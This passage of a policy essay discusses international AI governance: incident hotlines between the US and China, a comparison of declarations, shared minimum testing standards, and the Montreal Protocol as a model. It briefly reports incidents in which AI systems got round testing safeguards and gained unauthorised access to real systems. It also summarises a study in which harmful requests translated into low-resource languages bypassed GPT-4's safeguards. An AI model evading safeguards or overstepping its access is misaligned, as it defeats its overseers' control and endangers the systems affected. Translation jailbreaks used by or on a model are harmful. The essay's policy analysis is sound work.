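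An incident channel suits rivals because they can use it without agreeing on the probability of a disaster or revealing how their models work. But a government can pass on only what it knows. If OpenAI learned of the July attack only days later, as California alleges, Washington could not have used a hotline to warn Beijing until at least then. The channel will be most useful if both countries also require their developers to monitor their systems and report quickly.

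Sharing test methods is more delicate, because a detailed test of whether a model can attack power stations could help the other side's hackers as well as its safety researchers. Distrust is also high. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent described some Chinese models as "dangerous". The two governments may find it easier to start with tests of whether models evade human control, since neither gains much from the other's models escaping.

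Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported. The G20 includes the US, China and India, which are missing from the Call, but it cannot make binding rules.

### How the texts treat uncertain risk

The agreements differ in their legal force and in how directly they deal with loss of control:

| Text | Legal force | Loss of control | Threshold for action |
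|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on countries that ratify it | Not named | Each country judges likelihood and severity |
| Call for Control | Political appeal | Demands human control but doesn't use the term | "Capability thresholds", undefined |
| Paris Declaration | Promise | Named as a risk | None |
| Joint Commitment | Promise | Covers alignment and hacking by models | None reported |
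| US–China statements of September | Political agreement | Not named | "Incidents", undefined |

Only the Call explicitly cites recent incidents as grounds for acting. Its signatories refer to AI systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which is a fair description of what happened, whoever was to blame. Drawing on warnings from scientists and executives, they also forecast that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The incidents make that forecast more credible but can't show how fast future models will improve.

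In the Paris Declaration, governments and companies list loss of control alongside cyberattacks and weapons, without saying how strong the evidence is for any of them. Such a list is enough to support a promise to test models, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

Leaving the thresholds undefined makes a text easier to sign, but it postpones the argument over them until a company has a model that might exceed them. By then, the country where the company is based will have a strong reason to deny that it does. Governments could reduce this problem without agreeing on a number. For example, they could agree to hold an emergency meeting whenever any three national institutes report a dangerous ability. No single government could block the discussion, and a false alarm would do little harm because a meeting commits nobody to a ban.

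### One model in three places

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it in California, the EU and a country with no AI law. Without a common minimum, the company must publish its safety framework and the results of its own risk assessments in California. In the EU it must also evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can check its work. The third country's government has no right to information beyond what the company publishes elsewhere.

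Now suppose all three places adopt the same minimum testing standard. An approved laboratory must test the model for help with weapons, hacking ability and attempts to evade control, and send the full results to all three authorities before release. If the tests cost $3 million and take six weeks, the company goes through them once. If ten countries each required their own version, the company would pay $30 million, and running the tests one after another would take 60 weeks.

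The laboratory finds that the model makes people who attempt a catastrophic crime four times as likely to succeed. The authorities can respond differently. In the EU, the company has set its limit at a threefold rise, so it must add stronger safeguards before release. California requires the company to publish a summary and follow the company's own framework, and the company decides to use the same safeguards there. The third country's government can demand the version with safeguards, although it could not have afforded to run the tests itself.

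Whether this reduces the danger depends on what that government does. In the earlier example of attempted crimes, 20 attackers a year used the model, and each would have had a one-in-a-million chance of success without it. If the model quadruples that chance, it adds a risk of 60 in a million a year. Safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk everywhere reduce it to 6 in a million. If the third country allows a version without safeguards and half of the attackers use it, the added risk is 33 in a million. If all of them use it, the added risk is again 60 in a million, and the safeguards in California and the EU have not reduced the risk from these attackers.

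A minimum testing standard therefore gives the third country the information it needs, but doesn't make it act. Governments could add a minimum safeguard, such as a ban on releasing a version with weaker protections abroad. This would be harder to negotiate and still wouldn't help if the company published the model's weights.

### Objections to a shared floor

Nobody can enforce the recent declarations, which is their most obvious weakness. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the Paris text lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc, who also noted that it sets no shared risk limits. After the White House meeting, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans, Duball reported.

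Supporters can answer that promises sometimes lead to laws. Companies wrote safety frameworks after the voluntary commitments in Seoul, and California later made large developers publish and follow such frameworks. Legislators found it easier to require what the leading companies already did. But the Seoul frameworks were mostly vague, and the promises didn't prevent the incidents of 2026. A declaration is more likely to have an effect if it sets a date by which each government must report what it has changed, and the Paris Declaration has no such date.

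Others worry that an international minimum will become the most that any country requires. Once a company meets it, the company can tell every legislature that stricter rules are unnecessary and put local firms at a disadvantage. The danger is real in the US, where members of Congress have already tried to override state AI laws. A national government could cite a weak international standard as a reason to try again.

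In banking, a common minimum has left room for stricter national rules. The Basel rules set the minimum capital that large international banks must hold, and Switzerland has long required more of its biggest banks. It could do so because the rules were explicitly a minimum and because Swiss voters would have had to pay for a failed bank. An AI agreement should therefore state that members may go further. Members would still have to respect world trade law, so the agreement should also state that stricter safety rules are not in themselves a barrier to trade.

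Rich countries may also set the terms, because they have most of the laboratories and experts and their companies build the models. GCSP observes that India and many countries in the Global South are more concerned about who gets access to frontier models than about the dangers that dominate Western debates. Under a certification scheme, a poor country could lose access to AI because it couldn't afford a regulator, even if none of its companies had trained a frontier model.

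The Call's signatories accepted part of this criticism when they asked for expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. A fair scheme would go further by paying for that expertise and by exempting countries without frontier developers from duties that serve no purpose there. Rich countries would benefit too, because testers who speak languages with little training data, such as Zulu, can find weaknesses that an English-speaking laboratory would miss. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into such languages and bypassed GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. Developers have improved their safeguards since, but an attacker anywhere can still use a translation tool.

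An early agreement might also lock in poor tests. Diplomats work slowly, and a test that is useful when they start negotiating may be too easy for every leading model by the time they finish. Developers would then have a reason to train their models to do well on an official test that no longer measures anything dangerous, and the scores might falsely reassure governments.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, suggests a way to avoid this. Governments signed it while scientists were still working out what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The original text required them to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. It also let members tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds majority that included enough of the main users, and the new limits bound all members without further ratification. As the evidence improved, members moved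 from a cut to a complete phase-out. They also set up a fund to help poorer members comply and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

Ozone depletion was in some ways an easier problem than AI. A few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and scientists could measure the damage in the atmosphere. AI has no comparable measurement. But governments could still write the duty to test into the main agreement and let a technical body set the tests and review them every few months. That body would also need the power to drop a bad test quickly, even if it had no better one yet.
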